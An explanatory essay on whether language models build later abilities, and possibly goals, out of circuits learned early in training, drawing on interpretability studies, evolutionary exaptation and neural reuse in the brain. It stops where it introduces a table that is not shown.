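# Reuse of early-learned circuitry and what it predicts about how model goals form

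## What does it mean for a model to reuse what it learned early?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Some of its internal mechanisms form very early in training, while others, such as those behind a chat assistant's manner and values, form near the end. The reuse hypothesis holds that training often builds the later mechanisms out of the earlier ones, much as evolution adapts old organs to new functions. If the hypothesis is right, a model's early mechanisms offer clues about how its later traits, and perhaps its goals, will work internally. Testing it requires a fairly exact definition of a mechanism and of what counts as reusing one.

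The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function measures the error, which is larger when the network gave a lower probability to the token that came next. An algorithm called gradient descent then computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change. The process repeats with new text, each time starting from the weights the previous step produced.

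*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a full public record of the training phases for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the first and longest phase, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. These three phases produced the base model. Post-training turned it into an assistant, first by imitation of good answers, then by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. For the larger model, training the base took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

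The distinction between the two is less clear than their names suggest. The team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the later base-model data to prepare for post-training, so an assistant-like mechanism in a base model need not have come from ordinary web text. The team also released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so outsiders can investigate when a given mechanism appeared.

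### Components, circuits and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe the architecture as a set of parts around a shared channel. For every token in the input the model keeps a running vector of activations, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice:

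vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

In each layer, the MLP takes the vector as input after the attention output has been added to it. The final vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the attention and MLP outputs from every layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at each position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies into the current vector. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately, and they seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When researchers test components one by one, they most often test heads and MLP layers. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

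Every component reads the same running vector, so a head that forms late in training can use the output of one that formed much earlier, as long as the older head is in a lower layer. "Early" can mean either in a low layer or soon after training starts, and reuse refers to the second.

A single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so components are crude units. Many concepts show up more cleanly as directions in the space of activations, with the activation vector moving along a direction as the concept becomes more or less present. The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts that have the concept and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Steering means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are linear directions as a useful approximation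 with known exceptions.

When researchers don't know which concepts to look for, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds each activation vector from a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero at any moment. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total activity. Each feature has its own direction, and people or other models label it by reading the texts that activate it most. However, two autoencoders trained from different random seeds can find substantially different features in the same data. An autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint also works worse on another, so a feature that looks new after further training may be an old one whose direction has rotated.

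### The induction circuit on "a b c a b"

The best-understood early mechanism is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. Given "a b c a b", it predicts "c". *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces this circuit through a small 127-million-parameter model with 144 attention heads.

A previous-token head performs the first step. At each position, it attends to the previous position and writes that token's identity into the current vector, so the vector at "c" also carries the information "preceded by b". An induction head in a later layer performs the second step. At the final "b", its query is, in effect, "preceded by b", which matches the key at "c", so the head attends to "c" and copies it to the output.

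This mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can detect the heads by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measuring where each head attends. Both kinds of head also rely on other components. In this model, the first layer supplies a copy of the current token and a vector that is the same at every position, which the previous-token head uses to attend by position alone. When Fittschen and colleagues set the output of the first MLP layer to zero, the share of attention that one previous-token head gave to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03.

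Barez and colleagues report that in the models where Catherine Olsson and colleagues first tracked the circuit's growth, it formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In a pretraining run as long as Olmo 3's, that would be within the first 0.1% of tokens. The models are different, so the timing may not carry over, but it suggests how early a circuit can form and how much training is left for something else to potentially become dependent on it.

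### Three conditions, and three things that resemble reuse

In the strict sense, a model reuses a mechanism if the mechanism formed early, persisted, and now causally contributes to a function it did not serve when it formed. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Biologists call a trait that meets it an exaptation. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the everyday example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy.

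Whether a function counts as new depends on how narrowly it is described. If every function in a base model is described as "predicting the next token", nothing in pretraining counts as reuse, but if the descriptions are narrow enough, almost everything does. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model on one corpus, reset everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again on English with a new vocabulary. The induction circuit from the first stage stayed at its old positions and kept working, which they call reuse, but it was still completing repeated patterns. On the strict definition, their experiment firmly establishes the first two conditions, but it establishes the third only if "the same job on a new vocabulary" counts as a new job. A claim of reuse should therefore name the old and new functions and give a separate test for each.

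What a model learned early can persist without being reused. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes neural speech models that moved from one language to another, like a child adopted abroad. The models later relearned the lost language faster than controls that had never been exposed to it, and lost that advantage when the researchers removed the earliest layers. This is evidence that something survived and helped the old function return, but not that it served a new one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes four useful distinctions: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. Only actual use meets the third condition.

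A second confusion is to treat components shared by two tasks in a finished model as evidence that one task reused what the other learned. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and found heavy overlap even between unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. With one of their two methods, removing a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The shared components may simply be ones that every task needs. (Li and Subramani also use the word "reuse", but for components that recur from one input to the next within a task.) *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) adds that even a truly shared head may respond to different facts in different tasks, and that its output may affect later components differently. In any case, a snapshot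 of one finished model doesn't show when a component formed or which task used it first.

Training can also produce the same solution twice. Fittschen and colleagues started three runs from the same random network body but varied the data order, the vocabulary and its starting codes. All three runs developed induction heads, but no two runs had any in the same place. When the body came from a model already trained on English, the heads appeared in nearly the same places every time, with an average overlap of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a mechanism that looks familiar late in training may have survived from earlier or been learned again, and its position helps to tell which.

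A claim of reuse can hold at three levels. In the most literal case, the same components do the new work. In a looser case, the representation survives, so later components still read the same direction for, say, honesty, though different components now write it. In the loosest case, only the algorithm survives, and the components that carry it out change. Barez and colleagues cite examples of components changing in this way. These levels differ greatly in how much they help an investigator predict where in a model a trait will sit. If components are reused, the investigator knows where to look, and if a representation is reused, there is something to monitor. If only the algorithm survives, the investigator knows only what kind of computation to search for.

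### How researchers test for reuse

The obvious first step is to run the same measurement on every checkpoint. This shows when a mechanism formed and whether it lasted. It can also show that a new ability emerged just as an old component changed, though this evidence is only correlational. The directions that represent features also drift during training, so a signal that fades may have moved to a different direction rather than disappeared.

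Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing or resetting it and checking what the model can no longer do. Removing any large piece of a network does damage, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type, and also check the effect on other tasks. Ablation can also miss a component that contributes to a behaviour, because redundant pathways may preserve the behaviour when the component is removed. Barez and colleagues stress that ablating the final model shows what that model needs now, but not how the ability came about. Learning that requires intervening on training. Olsson and colleagues did so by building the previous-token step into the architecture, after which one-layer models acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop.

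Steering can test for reuse at the level of representations. A researcher extracts a direction from an early checkpoint, or from the base model, and adds it to the finished model's activations. If the behaviour shifts as expected, the old direction still has a causal effect in the new model. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, are well suited to this test. If the behaviour doesn't shift, the result is hard to interpret because the direction may have rotated. A shift also needs careful interpretation, since an added vector can produce a behaviour through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use.

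Grafting copies trained components into an untrained model to test what they contribute. Fittschen and colleagues copied the first layer and six induction-circuit heads into an otherwise random network and, after further training on 30 million words, recovered 79% of the advantage of starting from the whole trained model. Six random heads from the same layers, with the same first layer, recovered 37%. Without the first layer, the six circuit heads recovered 15%, so a graft can fail because it leaves out components the mechanism depends on. Re-randomising the circuit inside the trained model left 6% of the advantage. Fittschen and colleagues then wrote an equivalent circuit by hand, without copying any trained weights, and it matched the full advantage. The benefit therefore came from the computation itself, not from knowledge of English hidden in the copied weights.

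No single test covers all three conditions, so a convincing case needs checkpoints to establish the dates and show that the mechanism persisted, and a controlled intervention on the later model to show that the old mechanism performs the new function.

### What counts as a goal

The function of heads that copy tokens is fairly clear, but goals are harder to identify. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that finding a concept inside a model doesn't show what role the concept plays. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on it, and even a complete thought could be a belief, a supposition or an aim. Chalmers also separates attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its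 weights.

As a working definition, a model has a goal when it represents an outcome and that representation steers its actions towards the outcome across varied circumstances, so that it tries another way when the first fails. A disposition is any stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as honesty, flattery or harmfulness, whether or not a represented outcome produces it. Some philosophers would not require a representation for a goal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out the dispositionalist view, on which to desire something just is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible situations. But reuse is a claim about what happens inside a network, and a purely behavioural definition would not identify anything there that could be reused.

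We can then distinguish three things that a model can have separately. The first is a representation of a goal, which it uses when it describes a character who wants revenge. The second is general machinery for pursuing goals, such as keeping track of a target and planning steps. The third is a disposition to pursue a particular goal without being asked. A base model trained on enough crime fiction can represent a burglary and plan one on request without any standing tendency to commit one.

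*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies the machinery a model uses to pursue a goal, with the goal supplied by the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to move through grid mazes to a target square. The researchers could decode from its activations a rough map with the target's location and some of the planned moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. It made more wrong moves in larger and denser mazes, which looks like limited skill rather than a weaker goal and shows why performance is a poor measure of goals. When the door was removed and the key had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. The experiment cannot settle whether this reflects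 a learned pull towards keys or confusion about the task.

Some researchers doubt that questions about a model's goals have a factual answer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor probes of a model's internals can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the milder point that we can safely guess that animals are driven to feed, flee, fight and mate, but we have no comparable list for language models. The objection is stronger against the question of whether a model "really" has goals than against comparisons between checkpoints, where a researcher can hold the formal model fixed and test whether the same internal state steers more of the behaviour at a later checkpoint than at an earlier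 one.

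## What do evolution and the brain show about reuse?

The idea of reuse comes from biology, where a trait's present use is often a poor guide to its origin. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, noticed that some biologists used "adaptation" to mean a feature that natural selection built for its present role, while others used it for any feature that is useful now, whatever its history. Gould and Vrba kept the word for the first sense and used "exaptation" for a feature that evolved for another use, or for none, and later took on its current role.

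The simplest example comes from Darwin. The skull bones of a young mammal have open seams between them, which help the head through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have these seams too, although they only need to break out of an egg. Darwin inferred that the seams arose from the way skulls grow and only later became useful for birth in mammals.

Gould and Vrba give feathers as a longer example, which they present as a common scenario, not as settled history. Feathers first evolve as insulation. Larger feathers on the arms then help a running animal catch insects, and selection arranges them for that purpose. The resulting limb happens to suit flight, and once flight becomes useful, selection reshapes the feathers, the skeleton and the control of the muscles. The African black heron also uses its wings to fish, spreading them over shallow water so that their shade makes fish visible.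 The posture seems to be a new adaptation for fishing, but the wings look no different from those of related species that don't fish this way.

In this scenario, evolution reuses an old part, and later selection modifies it through what Gould and Vrba call secondary adaptations. If models are similar, we should expect a trait that appears late in training to consist of some early components and some late changes to them.

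Gould and Vrba also said that a small, feathered, running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that couldn't fly. Fossils establish whether feathers or flight came first, just as checkpoints establish what a language model learned first.

Exaptations also differ in how much change they need. Wagner (2020) contrasts the bat's wing, which required substantial changes to a forelimb, with eye lens proteins, which needed little more than for an existing gene to become active in a new place. Some enzymes need no genetic change, because they already catalyse side reactions that may become useful later.

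### How often a new ability comes free

Individual examples can't show how common exaptation is. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) estimated its potential in metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the molecules of a cell. They represented each network as a list of the reactions it contained, drawn from more than 5,000 known reactions. Starting from the network of the bacterium *E. coli*, a program changed the list at random, step by step. The only condition was that the network could still make all 63 essential building blocks of the cell with one chosen food as its only source of carbon.

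Barve and Wagner collected 500 such networks for each of 50 foods, then tested every network on the other 49. Of the networks selected only for glucose, 96% could also live on at least one other food, and the average was 4.86, about a tenth of the alternatives. The average was 9.75 for networks selected for acetate and 0.1 for those selected for deoxyadenosine. Networks with more reactions could live on more additional foods. The more chemically similar two foods were, the more networks tended to be able to use both, but the relationship was loose (the correlation between chemical distance and the share of networks that could use both was −0.42).

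These are counts of potential exaptations. A spare ability becomes an actual exaptation only when the environment changes and the organism comes to depend on it. The simulation also assumed that every cell could take in every food, and the count would probably be lower if cells lacked the right transporters. The outside researchers Quanta Magazine (2013) consulted saw the work as a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least in this one system.

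*E. coli* also provides evidence for a different account. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* (2016) argues that complex metabolic traits can arise one reaction at a time, with each reaction useful in some environment when it appears. In the laboratory, bacteria that had evolved to use one new nutrient adapted much more easily to a second. Earlier abilities shape later ones in both accounts, but in the first the later ability already exists, unused. Similarly, when a language model shows a new behaviour after post-training, post-training may have exposed a by-product of pretraining or built something new from an ability that was already useful.

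### Shared circuits in the brain

The brain is a closer comparison, since it is a network that learns. Anderson (2010) proposed in *Neural reuse* that evolution often favours using existing brain circuits for new tasks over building new ones. In this theory, a reused circuit keeps its "working", the simple operation it performs, and gains a new "use", a task that draws on that operation.

The leading example is a set of circuits that people use both to sense their fingers and to represent numbers. Anderson and Marcie Penner-Wilger suggest that one of these circuits supplies an ordered row of slots for storing values, which both tasks need. Magnetic stimulation of one shared region, the left angular gyrus, disrupted people's awareness of their fingers and their ability to compare magnitudes. Like an ablation in a model, this suggests that the region contributes to both tasks.

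Anderson drew three predictions from the theory. A typical brain region should serve many kinds of task. Older regions should serve more kinds because they have been available for longer. Newer functions should use more widely scattered regions, because when a function arises later, more circuits that it can use already exist, and they are unlikely to be next to each other.

To test the first prediction, Anderson pooled 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and reasoning. Each experiment subtracted activity during a control task from activity during the task being studied, which should remove whatever the two tasks had in common. Of 998 small regions of the cortex, 968 were active in at least one experiment, and 92% of those were active in two or more domains, with an average of 4.3. When Anderson divided the cortex into 66 larger regions,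 the average rose to 9.1. Apparent sharing therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts, which is also a problem for researchers who count shared attention heads or layers.

*Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2013) compared the brain networks for ten domains with random networks of the same size. Two regions counted as connected if both were active in the same task more often than chance would predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks for different domains overlapped by 0.60 in their regions, compared with 0.50 for random networks. They overlapped by 0.09 in their connections, compared with 0.14 for random networks. The brain therefore seems to use many of the same regions for different tasks but in different combinations, although the overlap in regions was only modestly greater than chance.

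The evidence on age is weaker. Researchers disagree about which brain areas are older, so Anderson assumed that areas nearer the back are, which he admitted was an oversimplification. Those areas were active in more domains, but the correlation (0.31 in magnitude) accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. In a commentary published with the article, Oscar Vilarroya called the assumption highly contentious and doubted that evolution follows any such rule. A recent area may turn out to be widely useful even when an older one serves few functions.

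Language used the most widely spread brain regions and attention the least widely spread. The difference between language and attention was statistically significant, but the difference between language and reasoning, for example, was not.

Several commentators questioned whether the imaging shows reuse at all. Brain scans are coarse, so two adjacent circuits can look like one. A region may also do several things from the start, without ever being put to a new use. Anderson conceded that much of the imaging data fits both possibilities, but argued that other evidence counts against them. Tasks that seem to share a circuit can interfere with each other, and a later function sometimes inherits features of the earlier one. Also, if local circuits could do almost anything, newer functions would have little reason to spread across the brain, since long connections use a lot of energy. Anderson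 called the existence of stable workings an empirical bet.

Other critics cited experiments in which surgeons rerouted ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That tissue developed circuits resembling those of the visual cortex, and the animals could see with it. Anderson replied that this is plasticity, because the tissue gained a new use by changing how it works. He added that the ferrets' vision was less sharp on the rerouted side, which suggests that the tissue was not equally suited to every use. In *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), Björn Lindblom objected more broadly that reuse also occurs in chemistry, genetics, physics and language, for reasons particular to each, so examples in the brain may be a fortunate convergence and not the result of one principle. Anderson agreed that the theory was incomplete but was not ready to give up on a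 unified one.

All of these scans show adult brains. Anderson and Penner-Wilger acknowledge that the data can't separate what evolution contributed from what happened during development.

### Learning to read

Reading is a better test of timing, because writing is too recent for humans to have evolved circuits for it. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen's theory of neuronal recycling holds that a cultural skill must use a part of the brain whose existing structure suits it. The theory predicts that the skill will use roughly the same area in everyone. Anderson reports that the region specialising in written words appears in the same location across readers of different scripts. The theory also predicts that the further a skill is from what the tissue already does, the harder it will be to learn and the more it will disrupt the older function.

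There is some evidence that new skills take over cortex that served older functions. *From Action to Cognition* (2021), a review, describes a comparison of people with different degrees of literacy. In people who couldn't read, the two sides of the brain responded about equally to faces. In readers, the response was stronger on the right, and reading had gradually encroached on the face-sensitive areas on the left. Nordt and colleagues (2021) followed children over time and found that word-selective cortex grew while limb-selective cortex shrank. Following the same children gives stronger evidence than comparing different adults, although the two findings differ on which older function loses cortex.

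It is less clear that this is reuse in the strict sense. If a patch of cortex stops responding to limbs and starts responding to words, the tissue has a new function, but the old mechanism may not have survived. The patch might still detect the same kinds of shapes and send the result somewhere else, or it might have learned a new computation. The first would be reuse, and the second would be closer to what Anderson calls plasticity. Changes in selectivity alone aren't enough to tell which happened, but the speed of the change may help. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) describes sighted volunteers who learned Braille blindfolded, and whose visual cortex began to play a causal role in touch after only five days. Such a fast change makes it more likely that the training drew on something already there than that it built a new circuit.

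### Small artificial networks

Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, evolved simple simulated agents both to catch falling circles while avoiding falling lines and to balance a pole. Each task on its own required at least two neurons between the sensors and the motors. Agents evolved for one task did little or no better than random agents on the other. The best agent evolved for both tasks also had only two of these neurons, yet it scored 95.8% on catching and 95.4% on balancing.

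The two tasks therefore shared the whole circuit and some of the stable states that its activity settled towards. During one phase, the neurons behaved almost identically in both tasks, so an observer with access only to those neurons could not have told which task was under way. The agent still behaved differently in each task because its sensors and surroundings differed.

This agent evolved on pole-balancing alone for 500 generations before catching was added, but Candadai and Izquierdo got similar results when they began with catching or with both tasks together. The order seems to have mattered little, so the result is not clear evidence of an old circuit taking on new work. A circuit of two neurons also has no room for separate mechanisms. The experiment shows that complete sharing is possible, but not that a network with billions of weights would tend towards it.

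Larger networks can share parts of a computation across tasks. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input at the next moment, on many tasks. Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, cite them for identifying "dynamical motifs" that several tasks shared. A motif is a recurring pattern in how activity changes over time, such as settling into a stable state that holds a memory. Tasks that share a motif share part of a computation, which can be hard to see in a list of active neurons.

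### Where the comparison with training holds

Gradient descent and evolution both make small, immediately helpful changes to what already exists, and neither can plan a better design in advance. This is the similarity that matters most for reuse, but most of the differences between them give less reason to expect as much reuse in models as in animals.

Evolution tries out variations blindly, while gradient descent calculates a helpful change to every weight at once, and this difference can affect which solutions they reach. Claret and colleagues gave a small network five logic tasks to do at once, with the same smooth, always-rising response curve in every neuron. Their evolutionary search never solved all five. On the hardest task, it never got more than three of the four input patterns right, even with ten times as many generations. Gradient descent solved all five tasks on the same architecture,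 in every run at the better of two learning rates and typically within 190 steps. Gradient descent may therefore be able to build a suitable new part in cases where evolution has to reuse an old one.

A network also has no genes to duplicate. In biology, new functions often arise when a gene is duplicated, because one copy can change while the other keeps doing the old job. Gould and Vrba give the example of lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria, whose altered copy now helps mammals make milk sugar. Ordinary training has no step that copies an attention head, so a new function must share a component with an old one, displace the old one, or develop in a component that was doing little.

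Organisms must also survive every intermediate stage. Barve and Wagner's program discarded any network that stopped being viable, but a language model that gets worse for a while keeps training. An old mechanism therefore has less protection in a model. It is likely to last if it still helps lower the loss or if later training doesn't push against it.

These differences change which of Anderson's predictions make sense for a transformer. Scatter is informative in a brain because long connections use energy, so a function spread over distant regions needs explaining. In a transformer, every head in a layer reads the same running vector and none needs a longer connection to do so, so scatter would not be evidence for or against reuse. The prediction about age carries over much better, because checkpoints show the order in which components formed and researchers don't have to infer it from position.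 If reuse is common, early components should contribute to more of the later abilities. But that pattern could also appear because the network first learned the components that every task needs.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, adapts a famous line about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." In a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she warns that a prominent structure may be vestigial, like an organ that no longer has a use. For example, some image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming. A strong response to one class therefore doesn't show that the network needs the neuron, and a leftover mechanism may even hold a model back.

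Saphra's remedy is to watch training and compare many runs. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together. One masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words, formed an internal structure and then quickly improved at difficult grammar. Saphra and colleagues have also used the random differences between training runs to test whether a structure and a behaviour vary together. Researchers can retrain a network, at least a small one, as often as their budget allows, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of birds to see whether flight always begins with feathers.

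## Why would gradient descent build on what is already there?

Gradient descent follows the local slope of the error, so it tends to make the changes that reduce the error soonest. If a network already has a useful feature, connecting that feature to a new task is often the fastest way to reduce the error, and little error then remains to train an alternative. A model with three weights is enough to show both this effect and the condition under which it fails.

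### A race between an old feature and a new one

Suppose the correct output is always 1. One weight, w, reads a feature that earlier training has already built. Two other weights, a and b, form a new feature in two steps, so they contribute their product:

output = w + ab

loss = ½(1 − w − ab)²

Let r be the remaining error, 1 − w − ab. If the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

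dw/dt = r, da/dt = b·r, db/dt = a·r

The old route's weight, w, starts at 0, and the new route's weights, a and b, both start at 0.01. The old route learns at full speed from the start. In the new route, the size of b limits how fast a grows, and the size of a limits how fast b grows, so both grow slowly while they are small. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

Either route can solve the task completely. If only the old route can learn, w = 1 − exp(−t), which reaches 90% of the target after ln 10, or about 2.3 time units. If only the new route can learn, its contribution p = ab follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). In that case, p traces an S-shaped curve with a long flat start and takes about 5.7 time units to climb from 0.0001 to 0.9.

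The result is very different when both learn together. Since a and b start equal, they stay equal, and da/dt = a·r. But r is also the rate at which w grows, so a is always 0.01 × exp(w), and therefore

ab = 0.0001 × exp(2w)

The old weight never exceeds 1, so the new route can contribute at most 0.0001 × exp(2), or about 0.07% of the target, and it ends at about that level. The new route was only about two and a half times slower than the old one, but the old route removed the error that would have trained it. The result also depends on the starting point. If a and b had started at 0.5, the new route would have ended up contributing 58% of the target.

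Suppose the old feature is present in only 80% of the training examples, while the new one would work in all of them. The old weight, w, soon handles its 80%, but the other 20% still produce error, which trains a and b. The new route grows slowly and reaches 90% of the target after roughly 35 time units. As it grows, w falls back towards 0, because the two routes together would overshoot. If the old feature covered 99% of examples, the same replacement would take about 700 time units. If the new feature worked only in the examples the old one missed, w would stay at 1 and the network would keep both.

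Reuse fails when both the old mechanism leaves an error that a new one could remove and training lasts long enough to build the new one. Whether the old mechanism then persists depends on whether the new one also handles the cases the old one handled.

### The same effect in larger networks

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture. The trained network sorted the images by brightness alone, although the features that normally distinguish the animals were still there.

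*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general analysis for cross-entropy loss, which language models train on. Once a network classifies an example confidently and correctly, that example contributes very little gradient, so its other features have little effect on the weights. The paper proves that when two features are coupled, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a two-class task and a very wide network whose behaviour is approximately linear in its weights.

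The paper's simplest experiment uses two interlocking crescents of points. When a straight line could not separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curve. The old feature only had to be good enough on the training data, even though the resulting boundary ran very close to some of the points.

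More data can make the simple feature insufficient. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares trained networks with an ideal compressor, which chooses the features that give the shortest total description of the data. With enough data, a complex feature that predicts better shortens the total description, even though the feature itself takes longer to describe. Near the amount of data at which the compressor is predicted to switch to the complex feature, a network may use part of that feature while still using the simple one. The experiments trained a new network for each amount of data, so they show which feature a network relies on at each amount, but not what happens to an old circuit inside a single network.

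### When early features help later ones

In the toy model, the old feature competes with the new one for the same job. An early feature can also be a step towards a later one. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, gave a network 30 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and asked it to compute the product of ten of them. The network learned nothing useful, because no smaller part of the product gives any hint of the answer. They then changed the target to a sum of products:

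x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

The same network learned this almost perfectly, including the final ten-input product. It learned the terms in order, and each one made the next easier to learn. Abbe and colleagues proved that a simplified training method, applied one layer at a time, can efficiently learn functions with this structure. A complicated ability is therefore more likely to build on earlier ones if the intermediate steps also improve performance on the training data.

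Sharing also speeds up learning. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses networks that must connect many kinds of input to many kinds of output. Each pairing is a task, and a network could give every task a separate pathway or send them all through a common middle layer. A weight on a shared pathway receives gradient from every task that uses it. In the paper's equations, the middle layer learns at a rate proportional to the number of tasks that pass through it, so the most widely shared pathway learns first and removes the error that would have trained the others.

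Training reliably produced the shared solution only when it paired each input type with at least about 40% of the output types and the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the network fitted the training tasks without developing a common representation. The network also learned the tasks at the same time, so the analysis explains why it would develop shared parts, but not why it would reuse a part it had learned much earlier. Still, pretraining on varied text gives a model many tasks at once, and a component that helps with most of them would receive gradient from most of them.

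### Holding part of a circuit fixed

The induction circuit is a good test of these ideas because researchers know its steps. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by an unlabelled image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. At first it guessed between the two labels in the sequence. After a long plateau, the loss fell abruptly as induction heads formed.

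To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues "clamped" parts of the circuit. Throughout training, they fixed some activations at the values a perfect version of that part would produce and let the model learn the rest. With nothing clamped, the abrupt change came after about 200,000 iterations. Clamping the whole first-layer step (the work of the previous-token head) reduced this to about 75,000, but clamping only that head's attention pattern made little difference. When they clamped the final copying of the label to the output, the model learned to match images in about 50,000 iterations, after only a short plateau. When they clamped the matching, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau.

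They concluded that three parts have to work together: the first-layer step, the matching and the final copying. Their mathematical model multiplies three quantities, just as the new route above multiplies two. If all three are near zero, changing any one of them barely affects the output, so each receives almost no gradient. This is a second reason to expect reuse, because a network that already has two of the parts can learn the third quickly, while a network with none has to develop all three together, which is slower.

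The old part's output also has to be in a format the new part can read. Singh and colleagues separately tested this by taking the first layer from a fully trained model and training a new second layer on top. Learning was much faster when both layers started from the same random initialization than when they started from different ones. Both versions of the first layer performed the right computation, but they wrote the results in different directions of the residual stream. In ordinary training this favours old components, because later layers have already adapted to their format.

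The induction circuit seems to need little from the rest of the network. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, 19 numbers describe the entire training of a simplified two-layer transformer. Only three of them grew large in the experiments, one for each step of the circuit. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed slightly sooner. So the parts of a circuit can depend strongly on each other without depending on anything else the network has learned, at least in a model this simple.

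### When an old part can no longer change jobs

In a follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) kept each image's label the same throughout training, so the model could now either copy the label from context or memorise it. It first learned to copy, then later switched to a mixed strategy of remembering the image's label and looking for that label in the context. The second-layer heads did nearly the same thing in both strategies, while the first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

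The researchers then tested how far the second layer could be reused. When memorisation was impossible, a model trained from scratch had great difficulty learning to copy from context, but it learned quickly if they gave it a finished second layer from the earlier run. That layer came from a model that had once used context copying, so they repeated the test with second layers from a model that had trained only on the mixed strategy. These also helped the new model learn context copying, but only if they came from checkpoints between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Later ones had probably become too specialised.

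They also continued training checkpoints of the mixed-strategy model on data that rewarded both approaches. Context copying appeared for a while when training continued from early checkpoints, but never from late ones, because the mixed strategy already solved the task. This matches the toy model, in which the new route hardly grows once the old one leaves no error.

### From addition to other arithmetic

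*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) studied the transfer of an entire circuit from one task to another. The researchers trained small networks on addition modulo 31, where the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks learned to represent each number as an angle and to add the angles. With ordinary training, the outgoing weights of the first hidden layer were as concentrated as if the layer used only about 154 of its 256 neurons, and about 85 neurons were almost unused. The researchers could make the network carry out the same computation with nearly all of its neurons by giving every neuron a gradient of the same size.

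They then trained both kinds of network on new tasks and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) each network needed to get 90% of unseen examples right. The first two rows of this table come from one set of runs and the last two from another.

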